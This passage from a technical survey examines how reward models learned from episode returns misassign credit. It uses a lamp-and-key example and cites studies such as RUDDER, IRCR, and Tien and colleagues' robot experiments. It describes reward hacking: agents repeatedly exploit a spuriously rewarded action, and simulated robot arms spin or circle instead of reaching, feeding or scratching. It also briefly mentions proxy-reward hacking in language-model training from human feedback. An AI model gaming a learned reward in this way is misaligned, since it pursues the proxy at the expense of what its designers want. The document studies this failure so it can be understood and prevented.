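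Tien and colleagues found the same problem in simulated robot tasks with preference labels. Some of the failures disappeared when they removed non-causal features from the reward model's input. Reward models also performed poorly when some causal features were unobservable, even though a policy could perform well without them. For example, a robot might learn to reach for the shelf where a key always lies, while its reward model cannot detect whether the robot is holding the key.

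### Too few returns for the number of steps

Least squares could separate the lamp's weight from the key's only because of the ten exceptional episodes. Without them, the data would consist of 50 episodes with both the lamp and the key and 50 with neither. Any two weights that add up to 1 would then fit every return exactly. For example, the lamp could have a weight of 1 and the key 0, or the lamp −3 and the key 4.

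Which of these solutions is learned depends on the training method. The *minimum-norm* solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights, gives each feature a weight of 0.5. Efroni and colleagues' method penalizes large rewards and gives each feature 0.495 at a penalty strength of λ = 1. The key's share shrinks as more useless habits accompany it. If nine always do, the minimum-norm solution gives each of the ten features 0.1, so the useless habits receive 90% of the credit.

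When there are few episodes, an irrelevant feature can match the returns by chance, without a common cause. If each irrelevant feature is present or absent at random with probability one half, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching ten returns of 0 or 1, so about ten out of 10,000 such features would match perfectly. With 20 episodes, the chance falls to about one in a million, and probably none would match. More data therefore quickly eliminates accidental matches, but it does not correct a weight caused by confounding.

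Recording every step does not make up for having few returns. *The Critical Horizon* (2026), which studies inspection in multi-stage processes, points out that a learner with only outcome labels sees what happened at each step but not whether the step was correct. Any test of a step must rely on how the step changes the distribution of outcomes.

Scoring each segment of an episode would provide more labels, but *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) found that when the scores are numerical totals, this hardly speeds up learning for an agent that explores well. This suggests that variety among the episodes matters more than the number of scores per episode. If a new episode repeats the same combination of lamp and key, its return gives no new information about how to divide the credit between them.

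### Neighbouring steps that look alike

Consecutive steps resemble one another. An arm that is one centimetre above the key at one step is usually touching it at the next, and the camera shows nearly the same shelf both times. A reward model that gives similar outputs for similar inputs will reward both steps and credit any irrelevant features in view.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation*, ran simulated robots with a random policy and calculated the correlation between the true reward at one step and the true reward at the next (the *lag-1 autocorrelation*). It was 0.54 for Half-Cheetah, 0.88 for the two-legged walker, 0.92 for the one-legged hopper and 0.97 for the humanoid that has to stand up. For two tasks in which an arm reaches for a target or pushes an object, it was only 0.01 and 0.02.

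Where consecutive rewards are highly correlated, moving some credit to the next step does little harm, because that step deserves nearly the same reward. In the lamp-and-key task, however, the true reward is zero at every step except one, and the states on either side of that step may look almost identical. The high autocorrelation in the usual test tasks therefore hides a weakness of smooth reward models. These correlations were measured under random behaviour and may differ for trained policies.

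Xiao and Yu regard the correlation as useful information. They model the reward function as a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model in which a formula called the *kernel* specifies in advance how strongly the rewards of any two state-action pairs should correlate. Pairs that are closer together usually have higher correlations. In their experiments, with five runs per task, the results depended on how well the kernel suited the task. The smoothest of three kernels did best on Half-Cheetah, the hopper and a swimming robot but worst on the two-legged walker. Xiao and Yu suggest that the walker's rewards may change too abruptly for a very smooth function to fit.

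The kernel adds an assumption about similarity but no new evidence about which step earned the return. Xiao and Yu construct a training target for each step by subtracting the predicted rewards of all the other steps from the episode's return. The gap between a step's target and its own prediction is then

R(τ) − [r̂(s₁, a₁) + … + r̂(sₙ, aₙ)],

which is the same number for every step in the episode. The kernel decides only how strongly each step responds to that shared error. With a signal variance and noise variance of 1, a step unlike any other responds with a weight of 0.5, while each of nine identical steps responds with a weight of 0.1. A distinctive step therefore moves more than any one of a run of similar steps. That favours a key that looks unlike its surroundings, but it favours a lamp that lights up the room just as much.

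### Symptoms that displace causes

Suppose a green light comes on at the end of the episode whenever the agent holds the key. The light indicates success but does not contribute to it. Because the light and the key always occur together, uniform averaging gives each a credit of 1.0, and the minimum-norm solution gives each 0.5.

A model that predicts the return can ignore the key if its prediction only has to be right at the end. The prediction stays at 0.5 until the light comes on, then jumps to 1, so the light receives the credit. This is an extreme case of explaining away. Arjona-Medina and colleagues point out that if the only reward arrives at the end and depends on the last state and action, the last state must contain a record of whatever earned the reward. Some late feature therefore always predicts the return at least as well as the early cause does.

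RUDDER counters this by training the network to predict the return early. If the network succeeds, its prediction reaches 1 as soon as the agent picks up the key, which leaves no credit for late symptoms such as the light. But the same training encourages the network to credit early correlates such as the lamp, which comes before the key and already allows a fairly good prediction.

RUDDER's other safeguard is to use the changes between states as input. Arjona-Medina and colleagues assume that these changes are statistically independent, so that a later change cannot carry information about an earlier one. That assumption fails in the example, because switching on the lamp and picking up the key have a correlation of 0.8, and the green light always turns on after the key is picked up. In their Atari experiments, the researchers also gave the network the current video frame alongside the change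 between frames, and a frame can show a record of the past, such as a score or a collected object.

### When episode returns are enough

Learning from returns alone does not always misplace credit. Efroni and colleagues proved that least squares recovers the information it needs under the following conditions. The environment has a finite number of states S and actions A, and episodes last H steps. The learner sees every state and action it visits. The expected reward at each step depends only on the current state and action, each reward lies between 0 and 1, and the return is the sum of the rewards. The noise is independent across rewards.

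Let D again be the table of counts, with one row for each of k episodes, and let M = DᵀD + λI. With a probability of at least 1 − δ/10, the estimated rewards r̂ and the true rewards r satisfy

√((r̂ − r)ᵀM(r̂ − r)) ≤ ℓ,

ℓ = √(¼ · SAH · log((1 + kH²/λ) / (δ/10))) + √(λSA),

for every number of episodes k at once. The limit ℓ grows very slowly with k. For any weighted combination of rewards with weights x, it follows that the estimate is off by at most

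ℓ · √(xᵀM⁻¹x).

This measures how much can be learned from the data about each combination. If we consider only the lamp and the key, the two relevant combinations are the sum of their rewards and the difference between them. After n episodes, the values of xᵀM⁻¹x are as follows.

| | Original proportions (45, 5, 5, 45) | Lamp and key always together |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp plus key | 2/(0.95n + λ) | 2/(n + λ) |
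| Lamp minus key | 2/(0.05n + λ) | 2/λ |

In the original proportions, both values shrink as episodes accumulate, but the agent needs about 19 times as many episodes to determine the difference as precisely as the sum. If the two actions always occur together, the value for the difference never shrinks, so more episodes would determine the sum more accurately without showing how to divide it. When returns are exact, a few episodes with only one of the two actions are enough to separate the lamp from the key. When returns are noisy, the agent has to average over many such episodes.

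No data can rule out potential shaping, but it is harmless because it does not change which policies are best. The difference between the lamp and the key does matter, because a new policy could do one without the other, which the policies in the data never did.

The uncertainty bonus in Efroni and colleagues' algorithm leads the agent to try such policies. A policy's bonus is ℓ times √(dᵀM⁻¹d), where d holds the expected number of times the policy takes each action. After 100 episodes in which the lamp and key always occur together, with λ = 1, the square root is 0.14 for doing both and 0.71 for doing only one. The larger bonus outweighs the lower estimated return, so the agent next tries the lamp or the key alone. If it tries the lamp alone ten times and gets no reward, the lamp's estimated reward falls from 0.495 to 0.08 and the key's rises from 0.495 to 0.90.

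If the agent knows how its actions change the state, the total regret with this bonus grows roughly as SAH√K over K episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The exact algorithm takes too much computation to be practical, but Efroni and colleagues also give a practical version that explores partly at random and learns how the environment works, with a somewhat weaker guarantee. For known environments, *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (2025) reached a regret of about H²√(SAK) from episode totals alone, which equals the best known result for the same type of algorithm with a score at every step. Chatterji and colleagues showed that learning is possible even from one success label per episode, if the labels follow a known type of formula.

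All these guarantees require the recorded states and actions to contain whatever determines the reward, so they do not apply when the key is missing from the record. The results for tables of states also do not necessarily carry over to neural networks, which must generalise to states absent from the training data.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) addresses larger problems with fixed data. It proves that, if the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough, learning from outcomes needs more data than learning from per-step scores by at most a factor polynomial in the episode length. *Coverage* means that no policy visits a state-action pair far more often than it appears in the data. In the lamp-and-key data, 5% of episodes contain the key with the lamp off, so a policy that always produces this combination visits it 20 times as often as it appears in the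 data. If the lamp and key always occur together in the data, this ratio is infinite and the guarantee no longer applies.

An agent that collects its own data can improve its coverage. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) measures how hard this is by *coverability*, the best ratio that any single data set could achieve. For the lamp and key, coverability is only 4, because a data set could contain the four combinations equally often. The paper's algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy in a number of episodes that grows in proportion to coverability and to the cube of the episode's length, if its models can represent the true rewards and values.

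The algorithm collects data by following a new policy up to some step and then switching to a fixed reference policy. It repeats this with the switch at each step of the episode. If the new policy performs both the lamp and key actions and the reference policy performs neither, one of these episodes contains the lamp action without the key action, which never happens in data where the two always occur together.

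Chen and colleagues also show the risk of fitting the reward model separately and then using its rewards to guide exploration. In the worst case, a wrong reward model keeps the agent in a region where it never collects the data that would correct the model, no matter how many episodes it runs. Their algorithm avoids this by choosing the rewards and value estimates together. Neural-network methods for return decomposition usually fit the reward model separately, but this worst case may not be typical.

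Good coverage is also a limited remedy, because large problems can require too many episodes to achieve it. Chen and colleagues constructed a class of two-step problems whose rewards depend on d numbers through a simple non-linear formula. The number of episodes needed grows roughly as d² when each step is scored, but when only the total is given, it grows exponentially in d for every algorithm, even one that knows exactly how the environment responds to each action.

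## When misplaced credit changes what the agent does

Misplaced credit is harmless if the agent cannot raise its total learned reward by pursuing it. In the example of the lamp and the key, RUDDER rewards the agent for switching on the lamp but deducts a larger amount if the agent then leaves the key behind. A reward model that gives a fixed amount each time the agent switches on the lamp makes no such deduction, so the agent can earn more by switching it on repeatedly than by fetching the key.

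### Rewards that keep every total

A learned reward has *return equivalence* if its per-step rewards add up to the true return on every possible trajectory, including trajectories that nobody has recorded. Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that such a reward has the same optimal policies as the original one. The proof is short. Let p(τ | π) be the probability that policy π produces trajectory τ. This probability depends on the policy and on how the environment responds, but not on the rewards. The expected learned return and the expected true return of π are

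Ĵ(π) = Σ p(τ | π) · S(τ) and J(π) = Σ p(τ | π) · R(τ),

where both sums run over all trajectories. If S(τ) = R(τ) for every trajectory, the two sums are equal for every policy, so a policy that maximises one also maximises the other.

The proof uses only the totals, so it holds however badly the model divides the credit. If the learned total is never off by more than ε, the best policy under the learned reward has a true expected return at most 2ε below the optimum. *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (2025) extends the result to tasks in which the agent observes only part of the state. The optimal policies also stay the same in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026), where the step rewards add up to the outcome minus a suitable baseline.

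Potential shaping is a special case. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s), the potential, and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over an episode, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving the last minus the first. If both are zero, the episode's total reward doesn't change. RUDDER's differences between predictions use the predicted return as the potential, but the prediction can depend on the whole history instead of only the current state.

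*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) applies this to conversations. Each turn before the last earns the rise in a potential that is zero at the start and end of the conversation. The last turn earns the final score minus the credit already assigned.

### Credit that the agent has to give back

The table shows RUDDER's rewards for the four kinds of episode. All of them start from a predicted return of 0.5.

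| Episode | Change at the lamp | Change at the key | Total, including the initial 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp and key | +0.4 | +0.1 | 1 |
| Lamp only | +0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Key only | −0.4 | +0.9 | 1 |
| Neither | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |

The lamp doesn't change the total, so an agent that considers the whole episode gains nothing from it. But the lamp's reward can slow learning, because the agent receives +0.4 at once and −0.9 only later. Until it has learned to expect the deduction, it may overvalue the lamp.

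The simplest variant of RUDDER is especially vulnerable to this because it judges an action by its immediate reward alone, as if later rewards averaged zero. They do average zero in the behaviour data, where 90% of the agents that switch on the lamp go on to earn +0.1 and the other 10% lose 0.9. But the expected later reward is −0.9 for an agent that has stopped fetching the key. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore offer a variant that also estimates later rewards. They caution that convergence to an optimal policy is hard to prove, since training can settle on a stable but suboptimal solution.

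In one of their experiments, methods that all preserve the optimal policy learned at very different speeds. An agent makes 20 moves on a grid, and only the first two affect the return. The right pair loses 50 points immediately and earns 150 at the end, while any other pair earns 50 immediately. Across 100 trials, RUDDER learned the task far faster than three forms of potential shaping, which add rewards but leave the 150 points delayed.

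The cancellation also depends on an accurate last prediction. Suppose the network has learned to rely on the lamp and still predicts 0.9 at the end of an episode without the key. The per-step rewards would then total 0.9 even though the episode failed. RUDDER's final correction of −0.9 would restore the total to 0, but this correction requires a true score for every new episode and is itself a delayed reward.

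Discounting can also upset the balance. Many algorithms multiply a reward that is t steps away by γᵗ, often with γ = 0.99, although Arjona-Medina and colleagues used γ = 1 in their experiments. With γ = 0.99, if the key comes 100 steps after the lamp, the key's rewards count for only 37% as much. The changes in the table then total +0.07 for the lamp alone and −0.07 for the key alone, so an agent with time for only one of them would choose the lamp. Potential shaping avoids this problem by adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) instead.

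### Other harmless changes

Return equivalence is sufficient for safety but not necessary. The first three changes in the table come from Skalse and colleagues, who catalogued the changes to a reward function that preserve various things computed from it.

| Change to the rewards | Effect on returns | Effect on the best policies |
|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping, with zero potential at the start and end | None | None |
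| Multiplying every reward by the same positive number | Multiplies them all | None |
| Moving reward between possible next states without changing its average | Changes individual episodes but no policy's average | None in the same environment |
| Adding the same number to every step | Adds an amount proportional to the episode's length | None if all episodes are equally long |

They also give the exact condition for two reward functions to have the same optimal policies. There must be a function Ψ of the state, which serves as a new estimate of long-term value, such that

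E[r̂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for exactly those actions that are optimal under the true reward. The expectation is over the next state s′. In words, no action may look better than the truly best ones once its consequences are included.

In the lamp-and-key task, this allows some misplaced credit. Suppose an episode has 10 actions, fetching the key takes 6 of them, and the agent can use any others to switch the lamp on or off. The model gives ℓ for each switch and k for the key. Switching throughout earns 10ℓ, and fetching the key and then switching earns k + 4ℓ. The agent fetches the key if k is more than 6ℓ, so the lamp's reward must stay below a sixth of the key's. (The condition with Ψ is slightly stricter and rules out any positive ℓ, because the true reward doesn't depend on what the agent does once it has the key.) Uniform averaging and RRD,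 which gave the lamp about 80% as much extra credit as the key, are far over the one-sixth limit.

Credit that is harmless in one environment can become harmful in another. Suppose a timer turns the lamp on at random, and a model gives +0.5 when the lamp comes on and −0.5 when it does not. No action changes the average, so this reward does not affect the agent's behaviour. If someone later puts a switch within the agent's reach, the agent can collect +0.5 at will. Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this for rewards that can depend on the next state. Whatever average rewards we choose for the actions whose effects differ in a new environment, some reward that is equivalent in the training environment will produce them.

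Whether an error matters also depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, discuss rewards inferred from a person's behaviour. A wrong reward that produces the right behaviour is good enough for imitating the person, but not for finding out what the person wants.

### A reward the agent can collect repeatedly

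In the earlier data, the lamp and the key always occur together, at most once per episode. The minimum-norm solution matches every recorded return by assigning a reward of 0.5 to each. But the lamp's reward is the same each time, so an agent that switches it again receives another 0.5.

| What the agent does with 10 actions | Learned reward | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Switches the lamp 10 times | 5.0 | 0 |
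| Fetches the key, then switches the lamp 4 times | 2.5 | 1 |

An agent that maximises the learned reward therefore ignores the key. The policies in the behaviour data had an average return of 0.5, so training on the learned reward made the agent worse than those policies.

Rewarding the level of a prediction instead of its change leads to the same failure. If the predicted return is 0.9 whenever the lamp has been switched on, a model that gives this prediction as the reward at every step gives a total of 9.0 for 10 switches. RUDDER would give +0.4 for the first switch and nothing for the others as long as the prediction stayed at 0.9, and it would subtract the excess at the end.

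Jia and colleagues proved a corresponding result for two quantities that developers use as step rewards. The *Q-value* of an action is the expected return after taking it and then following some reference policy. The *advantage* is the Q-value minus the expected return of following the reference policy from the same state. For any policy π, the expected sum of advantages equals the true expected return J(π) minus the reference policy's expected return. The latter is constant, so maximising advantages also maximises the true return. They also showed that Q-values lack this property and can produce suboptimal policies when used as rewards. The guarantee for advantages requires accurate estimates wherever the trained policy may go.

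### Why a good fit on old episodes is not enough

Return equivalence covers every possible trajectory, whereas training checks the totals only on recorded ones. Jia and colleagues proved a bound on the resulting error for least squares. With N recorded episodes of H steps and returns between 0 and 1, the error for a policy π satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ c · H^(3/2) · √(C(π) · log(M/δ) / N),

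where c is a constant and M is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true one. C(π) is the coverage ratio for π, taken at its worst state-action pair. In the lamp example, no recorded episode contains a second switch, so C(π) is infinite for the policy that switches 10 times and the bound gives no guarantee.

Coverage of single steps is enough, which is surprising because errors on separate steps can cancel in the recorded totals. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses between two actions at random for 10 steps, and the new policy always chooses the first. If the state does not depend on earlier choices, each step's ratio is 2, but the ratio for the whole trajectory is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The smaller ratio is the one that matters. In the lamp example, the model gives the lamp 0.5 too much and the key 0.5 too little. But if the data often showed the same later state both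 after lamp use and without it, the lamp's error would make some predicted totals wrong and show up in training. Jia and colleagues' proof generalises this argument, so with good coverage, cancellation cannot hide large errors.

Optimisation makes poor coverage dangerous because it steers towards policies whose returns are overestimated. A policy's learned return is its true return plus an error, and training favours a high sum. The error is +5 for switching throughout, +1.5 for fetching the key and then switching, and 0 on average for the policies in the data. Here, training selects the policy with the largest overestimate, which visits situations absent from the reward model's training data. A fixed reward model therefore needs data that cover every policy the optimiser might choose, not just the best one.

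A high correlation between learned and true rewards does not protect the agent either. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward on the states and actions of a base policy. It defines reward hacking as optimising the proxy and getting a lower true return than the base policy's. The lamp example fits this definition. If every recorded episode has 10 steps, the learned and true per-step rewards have a correlation of 0.69, yet optimising the learned reward lowers the true return from 0.5 to 0.

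Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation, and in training a language model on human feedback. The true aim in the traffic simulation was to reduce total commuting time. Average speed was a good proxy for this under ordinary driving, but after optimisation the correlation broke down and the true reward fell below that of the base policy. Not all of these proxies were learned, so the experiments show what happens when an imperfect reward is optimised, but not how often return decomposition produces one.

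Reward hacking can occur even while the proxy reward remains correlated with the true reward. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) compared agents from early in training with the agents that scored highest on a proxy, using 30 trajectories for each. The correlation between proxy and true returns was lower for the highest-scoring agents but still high, and it was negative in only one of four environments. Even so, agents often pursued the proxy at the expense of the true reward. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) respond by training the agent against the worst reward function consistent with a given correlation.

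### What refitting changes

Most return-decomposition methods add the agent's new episodes to the training data. Suppose the agent plays 100 episodes, switching the lamp 10 times in each and never getting the key. The data now consist of 50 successes with one switch and the key, 50 failures with neither, and 100 failures with 10 switches. Only a reward of 0 for the lamp and 1 for the key fits all these returns, so least squares recovers the correct division.

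Without noise, one such episode would have been enough to correct the rewards. Even with Efroni and colleagues' penalty on large rewards set to strength λ = 1, a single episode with 10 switches lowers the lamp's reward from 0.495 to 0.01 and raises the key's to 0.97. The more the agent exploits the lamp, the larger the gap between the predicted total and the actual return, and the stronger the correction.

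Uniform averaging corrects itself much more slowly. The lamp now occurs in 150 episodes, of which 50 succeeded, so its reward is still 0.33. The key's reward is 1. If we count only these two actions, switching the lamp throughout the episode earns 3.3, while fetching the key and then switching the lamp earns 2.3. The two options earn the same only when the lamp's reward has fallen to 1/6, which takes 250 failures in total.

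Even then the problem returns, because when the agent fetches the key and uses its spare actions on the lamp, the success raises the lamp's average again and makes switching the lamp without fetching the key more attractive. If the agent fully adapts to the new rewards before each episode and every episode stays in the data, it ends up fetching the key in only one episode out of six. The version of uniform averaging for continuous control stores the return with every step, so an episode with 10 switches counts 10 times. The lamp's reward then falls to 0.05 after the 100 failures, but the same feedback eventually limits the agent to one success in three episodes. These figures apply when every switch gets the same reward. If the reward can depend on whether the agent already has the key, switches made with the key no longer raise the reward for switching without it, and the agent can learn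 to fetch the key every time.

Gangwani and colleagues support the repeated refitting in IRCR with an analogy to the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples policies and moves towards the best of them. They argue that because their rewards correlate positively with the returns, maximising those rewards tends to produce a policy better than the average of the earlier ones. They leave a proof of convergence to future work. The argument fails in the lamp example, where the rewards also correlate with the returns but the new policy is worse than the old ones.

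Gangwani and colleagues acknowledge that IRCR's rewards can be "deceptive" when the trajectories stay in one region, and that someone could design behaviour data to produce rewards that lead to unintended behaviour. They say that some tasks may require careful control of how the behaviour data change, and they suggest combining IRCR with methods that encourage exploration.

Refitting can correct an error only if the new episodes contradict it. Suppose the lamp works only once per episode. An agent with learned rewards of 0.5 for the lamp and 0.5 for the key would use both every time, and each new success would fit the wrong division. Nothing would go wrong until the agent had time for only one of them. It might then choose the lamp, which has the same learned reward as the key and is quicker. Mild reliance on a spurious feature can therefore last longer than blatant exploitation. Efroni and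 colleagues' bonus for uncertain policies counters this by making the agent try the two actions separately.

The true cause must also appear in the model's inputs. If the camera cannot detect the key, the 100 failures still reduce the lamp's reward from 1 to 0.005 in a least-squares fit without a constant term. But the model has no other feature to credit, so the agent gets no guidance towards the key.

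The learned rewards also depend on which past episodes the program keeps. If it keeps only the latest 100 and all of them are failures with the lamp, the minimum-norm solution gives 0 to both the lamp and the key, which corrects the lamp's reward but erases the key's. Efroni and colleagues avoid this by fitting the rewards to all past episodes. In their robot experiments, Gangwani and colleagues kept the latest 300,000 steps and, separately, 10 episodes with high returns. Keeping high-return episodes preserves evidence about the key, but with uniform averaging it also preserves successes that include the lamp.

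### Episodes of different lengths

Misplaced credit can also cause harm without any particular spurious feature. If every step earns some reward and the agent can affect when the episode ends, it can collect more by delaying the end. In the earlier 1,000-step task, RRD gave 3.4 for the key step and about 0.05 for each ordinary one. This does no harm while all episodes have the same length. But if someone uses the same rewards in a version of the task that ends on success, finishing after 100 steps earns about 8 points, while wandering for all 1,000 steps earns about 48.

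IRCR can have the same problem because it rescales returns to between 0 and 1, so no step can have a negative reward. RUDDER's per-step rewards still sum to the return for episodes of any length, provided it applies the correction at the end.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, analysed this effect in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. A classifier estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert, and a common reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative. In their example, the expert moves from a first state to a second and then to the goal, which ends the episode. The agent can instead go back from the second state to the first and repeat the first move before finishing. With a discount of γ = 0.99, this detour earns less than the expert's route only if the reward for the first move is less than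 about 2% of the reward for the last one. With a fully trained classifier, that ratio is about 63%, so the detour earns roughly a third more.

A better classifier might not remove the problem. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) considers an ideal one that gives a positive reward for every expert action and zero for everything else. The agent can still prefer to loop, because it collects the reward each time it repeats an expert action.

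Rewards that are always negative have the opposite effect and encourage the agent to end the episode early. Kostrikov and colleagues trace both biases to the convention of giving zero reward after an episode ends. They have the model learn a reward for the state after the end, so finishing can be worth more or less than continuing.

The bias towards long episodes can improve results in tasks where the agent has to survive, such as walking without falling over. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that an agent can often solve such tasks as long as every reward is positive, however little the model has learned. A high score on a walking task with early termination is therefore weak evidence that a model has assigned credit to the right steps.

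## Evidence from simulated robots and games

In a simulator, the experimenter knows the true reward at every step and can hide it from the learner, then check whether a reward model assigns credit correctly. Most papers on return decomposition report only the trained agent's score. *Latent Reward* (2024) criticises earlier work for neglecting features that are irrelevant to the reward. The most thorough search for misplaced credit used reward models trained on preferences, so its results apply only partly to models trained on returns.

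### How to detect misplaced credit

The most direct check compares the learned reward with the true one at each step, but a mismatch is not always a fault. If the simulator gives a reward when the agent opens a door and the model gives one when it picks up the key, the two rewards may differ only by potential shaping, which is harmless. The EPIC distance therefore ignores potential shaping and changes of scale, and is 0 when the rewards differ in no other way.

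The result also depends on which steps are compared. Tien and colleagues used EPIC on their robot-feeding task to compare a reward model trained on error-free preferences with one trained on labels with some mistakes. On steps from the training data, the model with noisy labels was closer to the true reward (a distance of 0.136 against 0.165). On steps that agents visited during optimisation, it was further away (0.164 against 0.130), so a comparison on the training data alone would have ranked the worse model higher.

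*Gradient saliency* measures how much the learned reward changes when one input changes slightly. If a model gives the lamp and the key a weight of 0.5 each, the gradient shows the lamp's weight, and an experimenter who knows that the lamp is irrelevant can see that this credit is misplaced. But the size of a gradient can mislead, because a small weight on a feature that the agent can push to extreme values may matter more than a large weight on one that barely varies.

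Experimenters can also remove suspect features, retrain the reward model and check whether the resulting agent improves. This works only for features the model can do without, so it cannot detect when a model uses a necessary feature in the wrong way.

Experimenters test whether an error in the learned reward matters by training an agent to maximise that reward and scoring it with the true one. A bad score could also come from failed training, so Tien and colleagues checked whether the learned reward ranked this agent above or below one trained on the true reward. A good score does not prove that the credit is right, because an agent that always uses both the lamp and the key scores perfectly however the learned reward divides credit between them.

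Low error on held-out episodes is even weaker evidence that the model credits the right steps. If the lamp and the key always occur together, a model that gives all the credit to the lamp predicts every held-out return exactly, because the held-out episodes come from the same policies as the training data. The test also measures only the error in each episode's total, not how the model divides that total among the steps.

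*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) reports both kinds of error for reward models trained on returns. In one task, an agent earns rewards in a treasure zone only if it has first collected a key, and the model's only input is the agent's position. The table gives mean squared errors on test episodes, averaged over ten repeats.

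| Model | Error in the predicted return | Error in the per-step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No memory of earlier steps | 7.76 | 0.011 |
| Memory, rewards from differences between predictions | 0.36 | 0.010 |
| Memory, a reward predicted at each step | 0.49 | 0.002 |
| The same, with direct access to the current step | 0.39 | 0.001 |

The model with the lowest return error had per-step rewards about as inaccurate as those of the model without memory, which could not represent the key. The lowest-error model takes differences between successive predictions, as RUDDER does, but lacks RUDDER's extra training to predict the return early. Some of its per-step error may be harmless, because credit for collecting the key counts as a mistake when the simulator gives reward only in the treasure zone. The error also varied a lot between repeats. Still, choosing the model with the lowest return error would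 have missed the one with the most accurate rewards. The difference-based model also predicted returns best on the most complex of the five tasks, and its per-step rewards were again poor.

### Robots that pursue the wrong thing

Tien and colleagues applied all of these tests to preference-trained rewards in three tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm carries food on a spoon to a patient's mouth. In Itch Scratching, a robot arm must scratch a spot on a person's arm.

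The training episodes came from expert policies that took random actions in anywhere from none to all of their steps, so the data ranged from skilled to useless behaviour. The true reward determined which episode in each pair was better. A small neural network learned a reward from 52,326 such pairs, and an agent then trained on that reward for a million steps. For comparison, another agent trained on the true reward. The agents' results are averages over three runs.

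| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy on test pairs | 0.966 | 0.976 | 0.928 |
| Success rate after training on the learned reward | 0.100 | 0.603 | 0.013 |
| Success rate after training on the true reward | 0.827 | 0.990 | 0.970 |
| True return after training on the learned reward | −42.7 | −27.4 | −47.2 |
| True return after training on the true reward | −5.6 | 128.9 | 248.4 |

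In all three tasks, the worse agent scored higher under the learned reward. In Feeding, for example, it scored 277 and the successful agent scored 124. The worse agent therefore did badly because the learned reward was wrong, not because the training algorithm failed to optimize it.

The data set was smaller than the number of comparisons suggests. The 52,326 pairs are all possible pairings of just 324 episodes, and the 1,770 test pairs come from another 60. A learner trained on returns from the same data instead would have had only 324 of them.

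In Reacher, the agent folded its arm and spun. The reward model had correctly ranked an episode with a folded arm below one in which the arm reached the target. But high rewards were slightly correlated with high joint speeds in the training data, so the model gave speed a small positive weight. Spinning made the joints move so fast that, even with this small weight, it earned a higher total predicted reward than reaching the target. The model also rewarded the agent for increasing one component of the difference in position between the arm's tip and the target.

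The Feeding agent exploited the signed difference between the spoon and the mouth, moving the spoon towards and even behind the patient's head. It still fed the patient in 60% of episodes, so the success rate alone would have understated the problem. In Itch Scratching, the model gave too much weight to the commands for two of the arm's joints, and the agent turned the last section of the arm in circles near the itch without scratching it.

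More data did not reliably help. Tien and colleagues repeated the experiments with 780 and 7,140 comparisons. As the data set grew, success in Feeding rose from 0.057 to 0.437 and then 0.603. In Reacher, test accuracy also rose each time, but the true return rose from −13.3 to −11.9 and then fell to −42.7.

Tien and colleagues also tested Lunar Lander, in which a craft has to land gently, and Half-Cheetah. Lunar Lander showed the same failure at all three data sizes, but Half-Cheetah clearly showed it only with the smallest data set. With the largest, the learned reward correctly ranked the agent trained on the true reward above the one trained on the learned reward, and they attribute the latter's low score to its training. They think Half-Cheetah was easier because its reward depends essentially on forward speed, which the model received directly as an input. Half-Cheetah is also a standard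 test for return decomposition, so good results there may not carry over to tasks with more complicated rewards.

### Distractors, noisy labels and hidden causes

Tien and colleagues then tested what made the failures worse. In Reacher, eight of the 13 inputs, including the joint angles and joint speeds, do not affect the true reward. Removing all eight greatly improved the agent's performance, and the agent did worse the more of them remained. Removing irrelevant inputs generally helped in the other tasks too, but not in Feeding, where the input most responsible for the failure was one the model needed.

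In the Itch Scratching task, the agent still failed after the researchers removed irrelevant inputs, added data, enlarged the network, and supplied error-free labels and every relevant measurement. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right area, moves a minimum distance from its last point of contact and does not press too hard. The model did not combine the measurements correctly to detect this. When the researchers added an input that directly stated whether a scratch had occurred, performance rose sharply. The learned reward had failed to credit scratching, a real cause, because simpler correlates were easier to learn.

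The researchers also simulated people who make mistakes. One simulated person erred at the rate given by the Bradley-Terry formula, which made just under 3% of the labels wrong in one set of experiments. Others gave less weight to early steps, skipped pairs in which both episodes were bad, or picked the wrong episode 10% of the time. These errors and biases made the agents considerably worse, but test accuracy stayed high. With the Bradley-Terry labels and the skipped pairs, accuracy was at least as high as with error-free labels. One model with a validation accuracy of 0.995 produced worse behaviour than another with 0.985.

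Skalse and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry mistakes can help a learner, but this benefit requires the learner to see each pair many times. Tien and colleagues' data sets contain each pair only once, so the benefit does not apply and each mistake is a wrong label.

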